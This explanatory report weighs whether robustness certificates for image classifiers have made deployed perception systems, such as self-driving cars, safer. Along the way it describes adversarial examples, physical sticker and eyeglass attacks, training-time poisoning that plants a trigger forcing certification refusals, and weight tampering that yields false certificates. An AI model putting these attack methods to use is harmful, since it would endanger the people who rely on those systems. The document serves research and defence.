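# Whether certified robustness made deployed perception systems safer

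## What a robustness certificate says, and what safer deployment would mean

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers have produced such proofs since about 2017, mostly for image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image, score each class on a fixed list ("pedestrian", "stop sign", "truck") and output the class with the highest score. Much of the interest in certificates comes from their possible use in perception systems, the parts of a car, aircraft or robot that turn camera and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. When a perception network misclassifies a traffic light, the software that steers and brakes works from a false description, so engineers want a guarantee beyond a good score on a test set.

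People in the field disagree about whether robustness certificates have made deployed perception systems safer. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a certificate proves about a network and what else must be true for that proof to prevent an accident.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

In 2013, research groups led by Battista Biggio and by Christian Szegedy independently showed that a small, deliberately computed change to an input can make a trained classifier err, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Szegedy's group named such inputs adversarial examples. People often cannot see the change. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the classifier's output from a red traffic light to a green one. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial.

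Defences followed, and attackers broke many of them. In adversarial training, the best-known defence, developers generate attacked images during training and add them to the training data. This makes a network harder to fool, but developers still know only that the attacks they tried did not work. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set out to end this arms race by bounding the effect of every attack of a given kind. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise its test error above 35%. Its error on unaltered digits was 4.2%.

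The property in question is local robustness. Write F(x) for the class that the network assigns to an image x. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for combining many pixel differences into one number. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness levels 100, 150 and 200 out of 255, and they change to 103, 146 and 200. The differences are 3, 4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest of these, 4. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The ℓ1 norm is their sum, 7. The set of all images within ε of x is called a norm ball, and its shape depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 lets every pixel move by 4 levels at the same time. An ℓ2 ball of radius 4 lets one pixel move by 4 levels only if the others stay the same, or lets several pixels move by smaller amounts. Papers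 usually divide levels by 255 so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Nobody chose these balls because they describe what happens in front of a camera. Raghunathan and colleagues call the ℓ∞ ball a commonly used proxy for changes too small to notice, which are hard to define directly. The definition also leaves out correctness. If a network takes a lorry for open sky, a certificate at that image guarantees only that it will go on taking it for open sky throughout the ball. (Some authors, Kwiatkowska and Zhang among them, build the right label into the definition. On a test set, where people have supplied the labels, this is easy. On the road there are none.)

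### Three families of certificate

The ball usually contains too many images to test one by one. The three-pixel image has 9³ = 729 neighbours within 4 levels per pixel, and a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 brightness values, has 9 to the power 3,072. A certifier must therefore reason about all of them together. It is sound if everything it declares robust is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample.

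Bound propagation passes ranges instead of single values through the network, layer by layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate it with a toy network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). Both results lie between −2 and 2 before ReLU, and between 0 and 2 after it. The next layer adds the first value to three times the second, and simple interval arithmetic puts the result between 0 and 8. Continuing to the output shows that the first score is never below zero and the second is never above zero, which proves that the first class always wins, ties aside. The ranges contain every possible value, but they can be wider than necessary. The two first-layer values cannot both be 2, because the first is 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so the true maximum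 in the next layer is 6, not 8. In a deep network, this excess width accumulates until the bounds no longer separate the classes.

Better versions track some of these dependencies by carrying linear functions of the input through the layers. If the result is still inconclusive, branch and bound picks a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, treats the two cases separately, and bounds each one again. This method is complete if run to the end. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's strongest tools combined it with linear bounds on graphics processors. However, the number of cases can double with every split, and *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early complete solver, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth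 in the worst case.

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It takes any classifier, adds random bell-curve noise to the pixels of an image, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and outputs the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can move before the vote can change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The vote is then constant within an ℓ2 distance of

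R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The certificate holds because shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares cannot differ greatly. The winner's share falls most when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In the worked case, a shift of 0.3 could cut that share from 0.9 to about 0.75 at worst, and the share could not fall to one half until the shift reached 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved when the two probabilities are all that is known about the classifier.

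Smoothing works with networks of any size or design, but its guarantee relies on sampling because nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, accepting a 0.1% chance that a reported radius was wrong. The procedure abstained when the lower bound did not exceed one half. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies yields a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the worked case, because a finite sample can never show that pA equals 1. The certificate covers only predictions made by voting, so a system that ships the base network alone has no certificate. Voting with only 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds, but in their ImageNet test it led to abstentions on 12% of images.

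Lipschitz-bounded networks build the guarantee into the design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose L is known for the list of class scores, with distances in the ℓ2 norm, and let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the next. The prediction then cannot change within a radius of

margin / (L√2).

The √2 allows for the worst direction of movement, in which the top score falls while its rival rises by the same amount. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the radius is about 0.42, and the check takes no more computation than running the network once. Obtaining a small L is harder. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network the product is so large that the radius is almost zero. Designers therefore constrain each layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train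 for wide margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The margin of an ordinary network starts at 10.2 and drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is known. The constraint also rules out some popular designs, including the standard transformer, the architecture behind most recent large models, because its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

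### Counting certificates, and the stage at which they apply

Published results use three accuracy figures that are easy to confuse. If a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 unmodified test images, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then searches the ball around each of those 90 and finds a misclassified neighbour for 20, leaving an empirical robustness of 70%. A certifier proves 60 of the remaining 70 robust, for a certified accuracy of 60%. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust lies between 60% and 70%. A stronger attack can lower the upper figure, and a better certifier can raise the lower one. New attacks cannot reduce the certified accuracy, but that figure means little without the norm and radius. The 2018 MNIST result had a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a certified accuracy of at least 65% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

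*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes three stages at which certification can be used. In certified training, the developer builds the certifier into the training objective so that the finished network has bounds tight enough to be useful. This guarantees nothing until someone runs a check on the finished network.

Certification before release means running the certifier over a held-out test set and reporting certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that this figure is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball. The theorem applies to new images drawn from the same source as the test set, and it assumes that the true label never changes inside the ball. A finite test set also adds sampling error. So a car maker with a certified accuracy of 60% would have a statistical estimate about future images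 from similar roads, but no proof about any particular image.

Because each proof covers a particular image, a deployed system must certify every input at run time and have a fallback, such as slowing down or alerting a person, for when the check fails. If an attacker has moved an image by no more than ε and the check at ε succeeds, the original lies inside the certified ball and must have the same label, so the attack has not changed the output. A failed check gives no such guarantee, and an attacker can provoke failures to make the system useless. Speed matters most at this stage. Mangal and colleagues judge that smoothing, constraint solving and relaxation methods need too much computation for run-time use, and consider Lipschitz checks well suited to it. The 2019 certification procedure took 110 seconds per image, too slow to keep up with any vehicle's camera.

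### Four links between a proof and a safer system

"Safer" here means that a system in use fails less often, or less badly, than it would have without the certificate. This is a causal claim, and a theorem about a network supports it only if four further claims also hold. Each is necessary, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for missing evidence for another. Certified training is a partial exception, because it might produce a better network even if nobody consults the resulting certificates. That benefit would come from the training rather than the proof, and it would have to show up in how the network and the vehicle behave.

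A robustness proof has to hold for the program that runs, but most certifiers reason about real numbers, whereas computers round every operation to a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a certifier can bound the idealised network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one, because rounded sums depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with hardware and software. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the practical effect for one formally verified certifier and three small image networks. False certificates exist for all three, but the ones Murray found have radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates. That changed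 when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, as a malicious supplier might. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For an altered network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 7.9% were false. Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding and rejects the certificates found to be false.

Ordinary bugs may be the larger danger. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code for one Lipschitz method that let a network pass as certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius where attacks readily succeeded. At the 2026 competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 problems and had one answer marked wrong or missing its counterexample, while the fourth-place tool had 94. The networks tested are also sometimes stand-ins. The competition's test based on YOLO, a widely used object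 detector, replaces the detector's main body with a much smaller one and uses images 52 pixels wide, so a proof about it does not carry over to the full detector. Still, careful engineering can make this link hold for an honestly trained network of modest size, and it is the link of the four that researchers are best placed to repair by themselves.

The certified region also has to cover the changes that the system meets in use, and norm balls match these poorly. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large, so a ball is full of changes that a car with no attacker nearby will hardly ever encounter. The ball also leaves out common changes. If the camera shifts so that the picture moves by one pixel, the values along the edge of a white sign against a dark wall can jump by 200 levels, and a typical ℓ∞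 certificate covers 8 levels or fewer. Rotation, fog, glare and dirt on the lens raise the same problem. A certificate can cover such a change only if somebody first defines it as a mathematical set.

For deployment to be safer, a component's certified robustness also has to improve the behaviour of the whole system. A vehicle combines successive frames, often from several sensors, and uses a tracker and a planner rather than acting on one label for one image. One misread frame may do no harm because the next corrects it, and a stable label is little help if the estimated distance to the object is wrong. Mangal and colleagues, who defend work on certification, describe the effect of a model's robustness on the larger system as a relatively unexplored question. Answering it would require testing the moving system, in simulation or on a track, and comparing stopping distances, missed obstacles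 and collisions with and without the certified component.

Finally, someone must have relied on the certificate, and outcomes must have improved as a result. Reliance would leave evidence, such as a safety case that cites a certified radius, a regulator that accepts one as evidence, a release that a manufacturer held back because certified accuracy was too low, or a vehicle that slows down when a run-time check fails. Improvement is harder to establish, because accidents are rare and no one can observe the same fleet both with and without certification. The most practical substitute is to check, for each recorded failure, whether a certificate available at the time would have exposed the fault beforehand. In 2023 Mangal and colleagues wrote that practitioners were willing to deploy models that remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that certified defences were not widely adopted.

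## The case that certified robustness is worth having

The most detailed defence of robustness certificates comes from Mangal and colleagues (2023), who accept that few people use them. By their estimate, the literature on adversarial robustness was approaching 8,000 papers, and its effect on practice was still unclear. They asked whether the subject, however interesting to academics, was worth the resources they were putting into it. They concluded that it was, arguing that robustness matters, that norm balls are a sensible place to study it, and that proofs do something tests cannot. They had a stake in the answer, since four of the eight authors had helped to build one of the Lipschitz methods that the paper recommends.

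Kwiatkowska and Zhang argue more narrowly that provable guarantees are essential where a wrong automated decision can cause harm or high cost. Because certification takes so much computation, they recommend it for safety- and security-critical uses and suggest less computationally demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere.

### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Suppose a panel of drivers could list every change to a picture of a stop sign that should leave its label the same, such as dusk, dirt or an odd angle. The list would include changes of one or two brightness levels per pixel, which nobody can see. A network that changes its answer in response to such small changes therefore can't handle everything on the list, though a network that withstands them may still fail at dusk. This is the sense in which Mangal and colleagues call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for using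 a model in security-critical settings.

A sceptic can reply that invisible changes of exactly the wrong kind don't happen unless somebody makes them. Mangal and colleagues answer that somebody might, and cite physical attacks that researchers have built, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. These examples show that attackers can reach a camera, but they support the argument poorly because certificates usually cover much smaller changes. A patch of 10 by 10 grey pixels that shifts each one by 100 levels lies at an ℓ2 distance of 3.9, while published certificates for photographs usually stop at 1 or well below it.

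Mangal and colleagues' other argument for robustness doesn't depend on an attacker. They imagine a classifier that has learned to associate dogs with tennis balls, and so labels a cat beside a tennis ball as a dog. It relies on something no person would accept as a reason for the label. The same is true of a network whose label flips because of a meaningless pixel pattern, so each adversarial example is evidence that the network lacks what they call conceptual soundness. They doubt that scale alone will supply it, because adversarial images are almost by design unlike anything a larger collection of natural images would contain, and the largest models of 2023 still failed on them. This is a good reason to want robustness, but a certificate is weak evidence of conceptual soundness, because the dog classifier could be perfectly stable against small pixel changes and still rely on the tennis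 ball.

### Why a norm, when meaning is what matters

Everyone in this debate would prefer a guarantee that covers all images with the same meaning, but Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify that set. A proof about every member of a set needs an exact test for membership. For a norm ball, the test is arithmetic on pixel differences. For sameness of meaning, the only general candidate is a second trained network that scores how alike two images are, and that network has its own adversarial examples. An attacker could look for an image that seems unchanged to people but that the classifier gets wrong and the second network wrongly scores as different. The proof would not cover that image, so a certificate claiming to cover every image with the same meaning would be false.

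The argument rules out a general definition, but it leaves room for particular changes that have a formula. The rotated versions of a photograph do not form a norm ball in pixel space. Rotation has a single parameter, however, and "every angle up to 10 degrees" is a norm ball in that parameter. Researchers have adapted bound propagation and smoothing to sets of this kind, which is why Mangal and colleagues describe norm robustness as the bedrock for other sorts. (They also cite studies in which training for norm robustness helped with natural distribution shift, which is a separate empirical claim.)

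The method carries over to new kinds of change without the guarantee, because each change needs its own formula and proof. Nobody has a formula for an unfamiliar vehicle or a half-hidden pedestrian. The norm is therefore a workable substitute in the sense that researchers can start working on it.

### Ending the cycle of broken defences

Most people in the field are persuaded by the history of uncertified defenses. Brau and colleagues recount how input filters, denoisers and detectors of odd inputs each resisted the known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack defeated them. Adversarial training has a related weakness. It tries to reduce the worst loss within the perturbation ball around each input, but it can only estimate that loss by running attacks, so the estimate is too low.

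Recent papers still make this complaint. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, ranks the literature's untested assumptions, and the first is that today's attack suites will remain adequate. New attacks routinely get past suites that people once thought sufficient, so a leaderboard ranking holds only for a time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites the same history as its reason for turning to certificates.

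A proof about one image settles the matter for that image. The lower bound that Mangal and colleagues proved extends this to a whole model, where they thought earlier papers had been vague. Let images come from some source, and let an attacker move each one by at most ε, using any rule, random or not. Then, for every such attacker,

accuracy on the attacked images ≥ certified accuracy on the original images.

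To prove the theorem, suppose the network classifies an image correctly and with a certificate at ε, and an attacker moves the image somewhere inside the ball. The certificate guarantees that the output stays the same, and the theorem assumes that the true label does too, so the answer is still correct. Some other images may also stay correctly classified under attack, so the result is a lower bound and not an equality.

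The theorem assumes that any two images from the source with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label is constant within ε of every image from the source. The proof uses only the second assumption, but the second cannot hold without the first. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog were 1.5ε apart, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. An evaluator who scores each attacked image against the label of the original needs neither assumption.

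A recent result gives an idea of the numbers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained a Lipschitz-bounded network with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and reported a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, enough to change one brightness value by 36 levels. The theorem is about the long-run share of images from the source, whereas 81.7% is a measurement on 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, connects the two. For n independent test images,

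P(|measured − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The sampling error is therefore about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and no attacker confined to that radius could be expected to push accuracy below about 80.3%. The error is much larger for smaller samples. Researchers usually certify smoothed ImageNet classifiers on only 500 images, 1% of the validation set, because the procedure is so slow. The same formula then allows an error of 6.1 points.

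No attack-based test can support a statement like this one, and it is the strongest point in the defenders' case, but it depends on several conditions. The inequality assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the model, and researchers have been comparing models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for years. The certificates also have to be sound. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt saves computation by training in reduced precision, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The images met in use have to come from the same source as the test set, which is not guaranteed for a car in a new city. Finally, the attacker has to stay inside the certified ball. Certificates permanently end the cycle of attack and defence within it, but an attacker using a sticker has no reason to respect that limit.

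### Refusing to answer when the proof fails

The lower bound describes an average over many images, but a driver or a flight computer depends more on the result for the current image. Run-time certification checks robustness at that image. Mangal and colleagues define a wrapped model that outputs the network's class if the certifier proves robustness at the current image, and otherwise outputs ⊥, meaning "no answer". They prove that whenever the wrapped model outputs a class, an attacker limited to ε has not altered the outcome.

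*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds refusal to the network as an extra class. Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz bound on the class scores. Suppose a network with L = 1 scores "stop sign" at 2.0 and "speed limit" at 1.5. At ε = 0.25 the refusal class scores 1.85, so the network answers "stop sign". At ε = 0.5 it scores 2.21, so the network refuses. The extra class is trained like any other, which pushes the network to avoid refusals as well as mistakes.

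If the network checks robustness at ε/2, the design also guarantees that two images within ε of each other can never receive different classes, although the network may refuse one or both. If it accepts both, the image halfway between them lies inside both certified balls, so both must share its label. This guarantee is much wider than a test-set average because it covers every possible input, including images unlike any in a test set. However, it doesn't ensure that the answers are correct, and a network that refuses everything also satisfies it.

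A system that refuses inputs it cannot certify also needs a fallback to handle them. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who tamper with training, either by poisoning the data or by changing the training objective, so that a chosen trigger in the image later makes certification fail almost every time. The fallback must then handle the system's full load, even though tests on harmless data would have suggested that it is rarely needed. The paper recommends proving a worst-case limit on how often an attacker can force a refusal. Without such a limit, an attacker could stop a car at will if its fallback is to slow down. That may be better than letting the attacker make the car misread signs, but somebody has to compare the two risks for the particular vehicle and road.

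Outside Lipschitz-bounded networks, run-time checks are usually too slow, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to speed them up. In one version of its method, developers run the slow certification on a small calibration set of images, then use the results to certify later images quickly. Its fastest reported variant cut total computation by a factor of 39. The trade-off is a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs like the calibration images but not for each input separately. This removes part of the appeal of certificates, because an attacker chooses the input.

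### Can a network be both accurate and robust?

Certified networks have so far been less accurate than ordinary ones, and some theorists have argued that this is unavoidable. The best-known argument relies on a constructed data source on which any highly accurate classifier must be easy to attack. Mangal and colleagues reply that the classes in that construction overlap, so two nearly identical inputs can have different true labels. A classifier should not have to give both inputs the same label, because an adversarial example is supposed to cause a mistake, and switching from one valid label to another is not a mistake.

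In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four standard datasets of real images. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 54 brightness levels out of 255, while experiments usually let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 levels. In the other datasets, differently labelled images were also more than twice the attacker's limit (2ε) apart once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

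They then proved that separated data always permit a classifier that is both accurate and robust. One such classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest image in each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image is 0 levels from its own class and at least 54 from every other. If an attacker changes it by 20 levels, it is at most 20 from its own class and at least 34 from the others, so the classifier still chooses the right class. The same is true for any change below 27 levels.

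This classifier, however, requires every image that belongs to each class, including those that nobody has taken yet. If a developer uses the training set instead, the rule copies the label of the nearest training image, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that to work on new photographs. Yang and colleagues say that existing training methods fall short of what their theorem permits.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, question the premise that classes are separated. They give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. When labels are uncertain, even a perfect classifier makes some errors, and requiring the same answer throughout a ball adds more, because the ball mixes regions where different labels are likely. For one CIFAR-10 setting, they estimate that certified accuracy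 cannot exceed 67.49%; the best method of 2023 had reached 62.84%. This limit depends on the ball's norm and radius, so it does not contradict the higher LipNeXt figure, which uses different ones. It also depends on an estimate of how much the classes overlap. Still, they have found a gap in the no-trade-off argument, because standard datasets record one label per image, and measuring distances between labelled images cannot reveal that some of the labels were guesses. A classifier is right to refuse to label an image with no certain label, as may be the case for a distant shape at dusk.

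Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that for any data separated by 2ε, some function classifies everything correctly and passes a simple Lipschitz check at ε everywhere it needs to. So although a fast certifier might fail to recognise a given robust classifier, this obstacle is not fundamental either. For this reason, Mangal and colleagues put their hopes in certified training, which only has to find a network that the certifier can handle. They saw much less promise in certifying networks after training, citing tools from 2021 that could take five minutes per image and still settled at most 80% of cases on a small network.

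Leino also showed why finding that function is hard. Most Lipschitz-bounded networks are made of flat pieces that meet at corners. For example, a network with two inputs might use the larger input as its score, and output class A when both are negative and class B otherwise. The input (0.8ε, 0.8ε) lies 1.13ε from the nearest point of class A, so it is robust at ε, but its score is only 0.8ε and the check fails. Rounding off the corner takes many more small flat pieces. In Leino's experiment, two neurons were enough to draw the right boundary, but certifying nearly all the points around it took about 200. The problem grows with dimension. Where 100 flat surfaces meet, an input almost 10ε from the boundary can fail a check at ε. Extra neurons round corners only near training images, so new images may remain uncertified.

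A more serious difficulty is that the training data may not contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that for any amount of training data there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method can find one that is both. In their construction, every input is a row of +1s and −1s followed by one tiny number. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each row, and the sign of the tiny number always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to label every input correctly. An attacker can erase the tiny number, so a robust classifier has to predict the label from the row alone. With a million training examples, rows of 26 entries are enough to make this infeasible. There are 67 million possible rows, so the examples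 cover at most 1.5% of them, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Photographs are a less extreme case, but Prach and Lampert found traces of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, and a standard network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. A robust classifier can't use signals that faint, because a small attack can overwrite them. They also found that a Lipschitz-bounded network could fit the training images almost perfectly, with certificates, and still do much worse on new ones. This suggests that such networks are limited more by a shortage of data than by their size.

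In the LipNeXt experiments without extra data, quadrupling the network's parameters to 256 million raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius tested from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding artificially generated images to the larger network's training data raised that certified accuracy to 54.9%. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% would take six doublings, or 64 times as many images, and they expect the gains to shrink along the way.

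## The case that certificates promise more than they deliver

Most critics of robustness certificates accept the theorems but object to what people read into them. Some of the sharpest objections come from researchers who build certifiers.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certified radius is a distance within which no input receives a different class from the current one. Papers on certification often describe it instead as a distance within which there are no adversarial examples. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) call this description inaccurate in *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The two descriptions agree only if the network has classified the current input correctly, and a car on the road has no labels to check that against.

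Their theorem states formally that an input x can have a certificate of size ε whether its predicted class is correct or incorrect, so the certificate can't be used to tell whether anyone has tampered with x. Their example is a smoothed classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the same class, with a vote share of 0.75. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and one rival class gets the remaining votes, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674), or about 0.34. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time.

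An altered image can also receive a certificate. Suppose a picture of a stop sign lies 0.5 from a flat boundary, and the network classifies anything past that boundary as "speed limit". If an attacker moves the picture 0.9 straight across, it lands 0.4 past the boundary, and a certifier can validly certify the "speed limit" prediction at any radius below 0.4.

Defenders reply that their standard measure, certified accuracy, already accounts for this because it excludes misclassified images. The constant classifier would score 10%, and nobody would deploy it. Brau and colleagues, who work on certification, say that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They add that no current method comes close to certifying correctness at run time, because that would require access to the true answer. Certified accuracy therefore answers the objection only before deployment.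 The lower-bound theorem extends that answer to the average over future attacked images, but not to the individual frame a car is processing.

For a single frame, the defenders reply instead that the system should demand a large enough radius. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 would reject the altered stop sign, and the attacker would have to change the image by at least 1.0 to get the wrong answer accepted. Cullen and colleagues agree that passing a check at ε protects the answer from an attacker limited to ε, but they doubt that the people deploying a model can know the attacker's limit.

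The limit also has to be in the right norm. Cullen and colleagues give a conversion: for inputs with d values, a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm covers changes in a norm ℓq with q > p only up to

r · d^(1/q − 1/p).

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 therefore does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one brightness level out of 255, since that moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.52.

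Certificates can even help an attacker. If an online service reports a certified radius of 0.3 with its answer, the attacker knows that no smaller change will work and can start searching at 0.3. Cullen and colleagues advise developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They think the only reliable information certification gives a deployed system is that an input lacks a certificate. Their view is closer to the defenders' than their title suggests, because a system that refuses uncertified inputs acts on that information.

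### Attackers who ignore the rules

Whether anyone can name the attacker's limit depends on who the attackers are. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked what real attackers would be free to do. They sorted attackers by the inputs each may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
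|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | Disguising a banned visitor's face from cameras while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

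More than fifty papers on defences had assumed that an attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm ball. This assumption comes closest to the first row, for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case. People who pirate a boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, and a spammer composes the whole image from scratch. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, but they can make a bigger one if it fails.

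The danger the papers cited most often was that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately. Defenders of certification still cite another example they criticize, eyeglasses that fool face recognition. They argue that an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools the guard too.

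Gilmer and colleagues reasoned from scenarios, whereas Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. (Most attacks in research papers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel to push the network towards an error.) The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. A security company also gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small part of the remainder, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

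Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Someone running a criminal business might well prefer the faster team's method, but academic papers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

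Later papers point the same way, though not all of them add new evidence. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), testers who had attacked those products to find weaknesses wrote that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones. Rudimentary methods also tricked many vision models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim by Apruzzese and co-workers that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls attacks that need a model's parameters unrealistic against most deployed systems, since companies keep the parameters secret. It also describes a way around this, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and hopes that whatever fools the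 substitute will fool the target.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on real products, but a demonstration doesn't show that criminals use the attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from the ATLAS catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. One recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, so it was unclear who else would want to. The closest evidence on cars is mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs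 they have detected.

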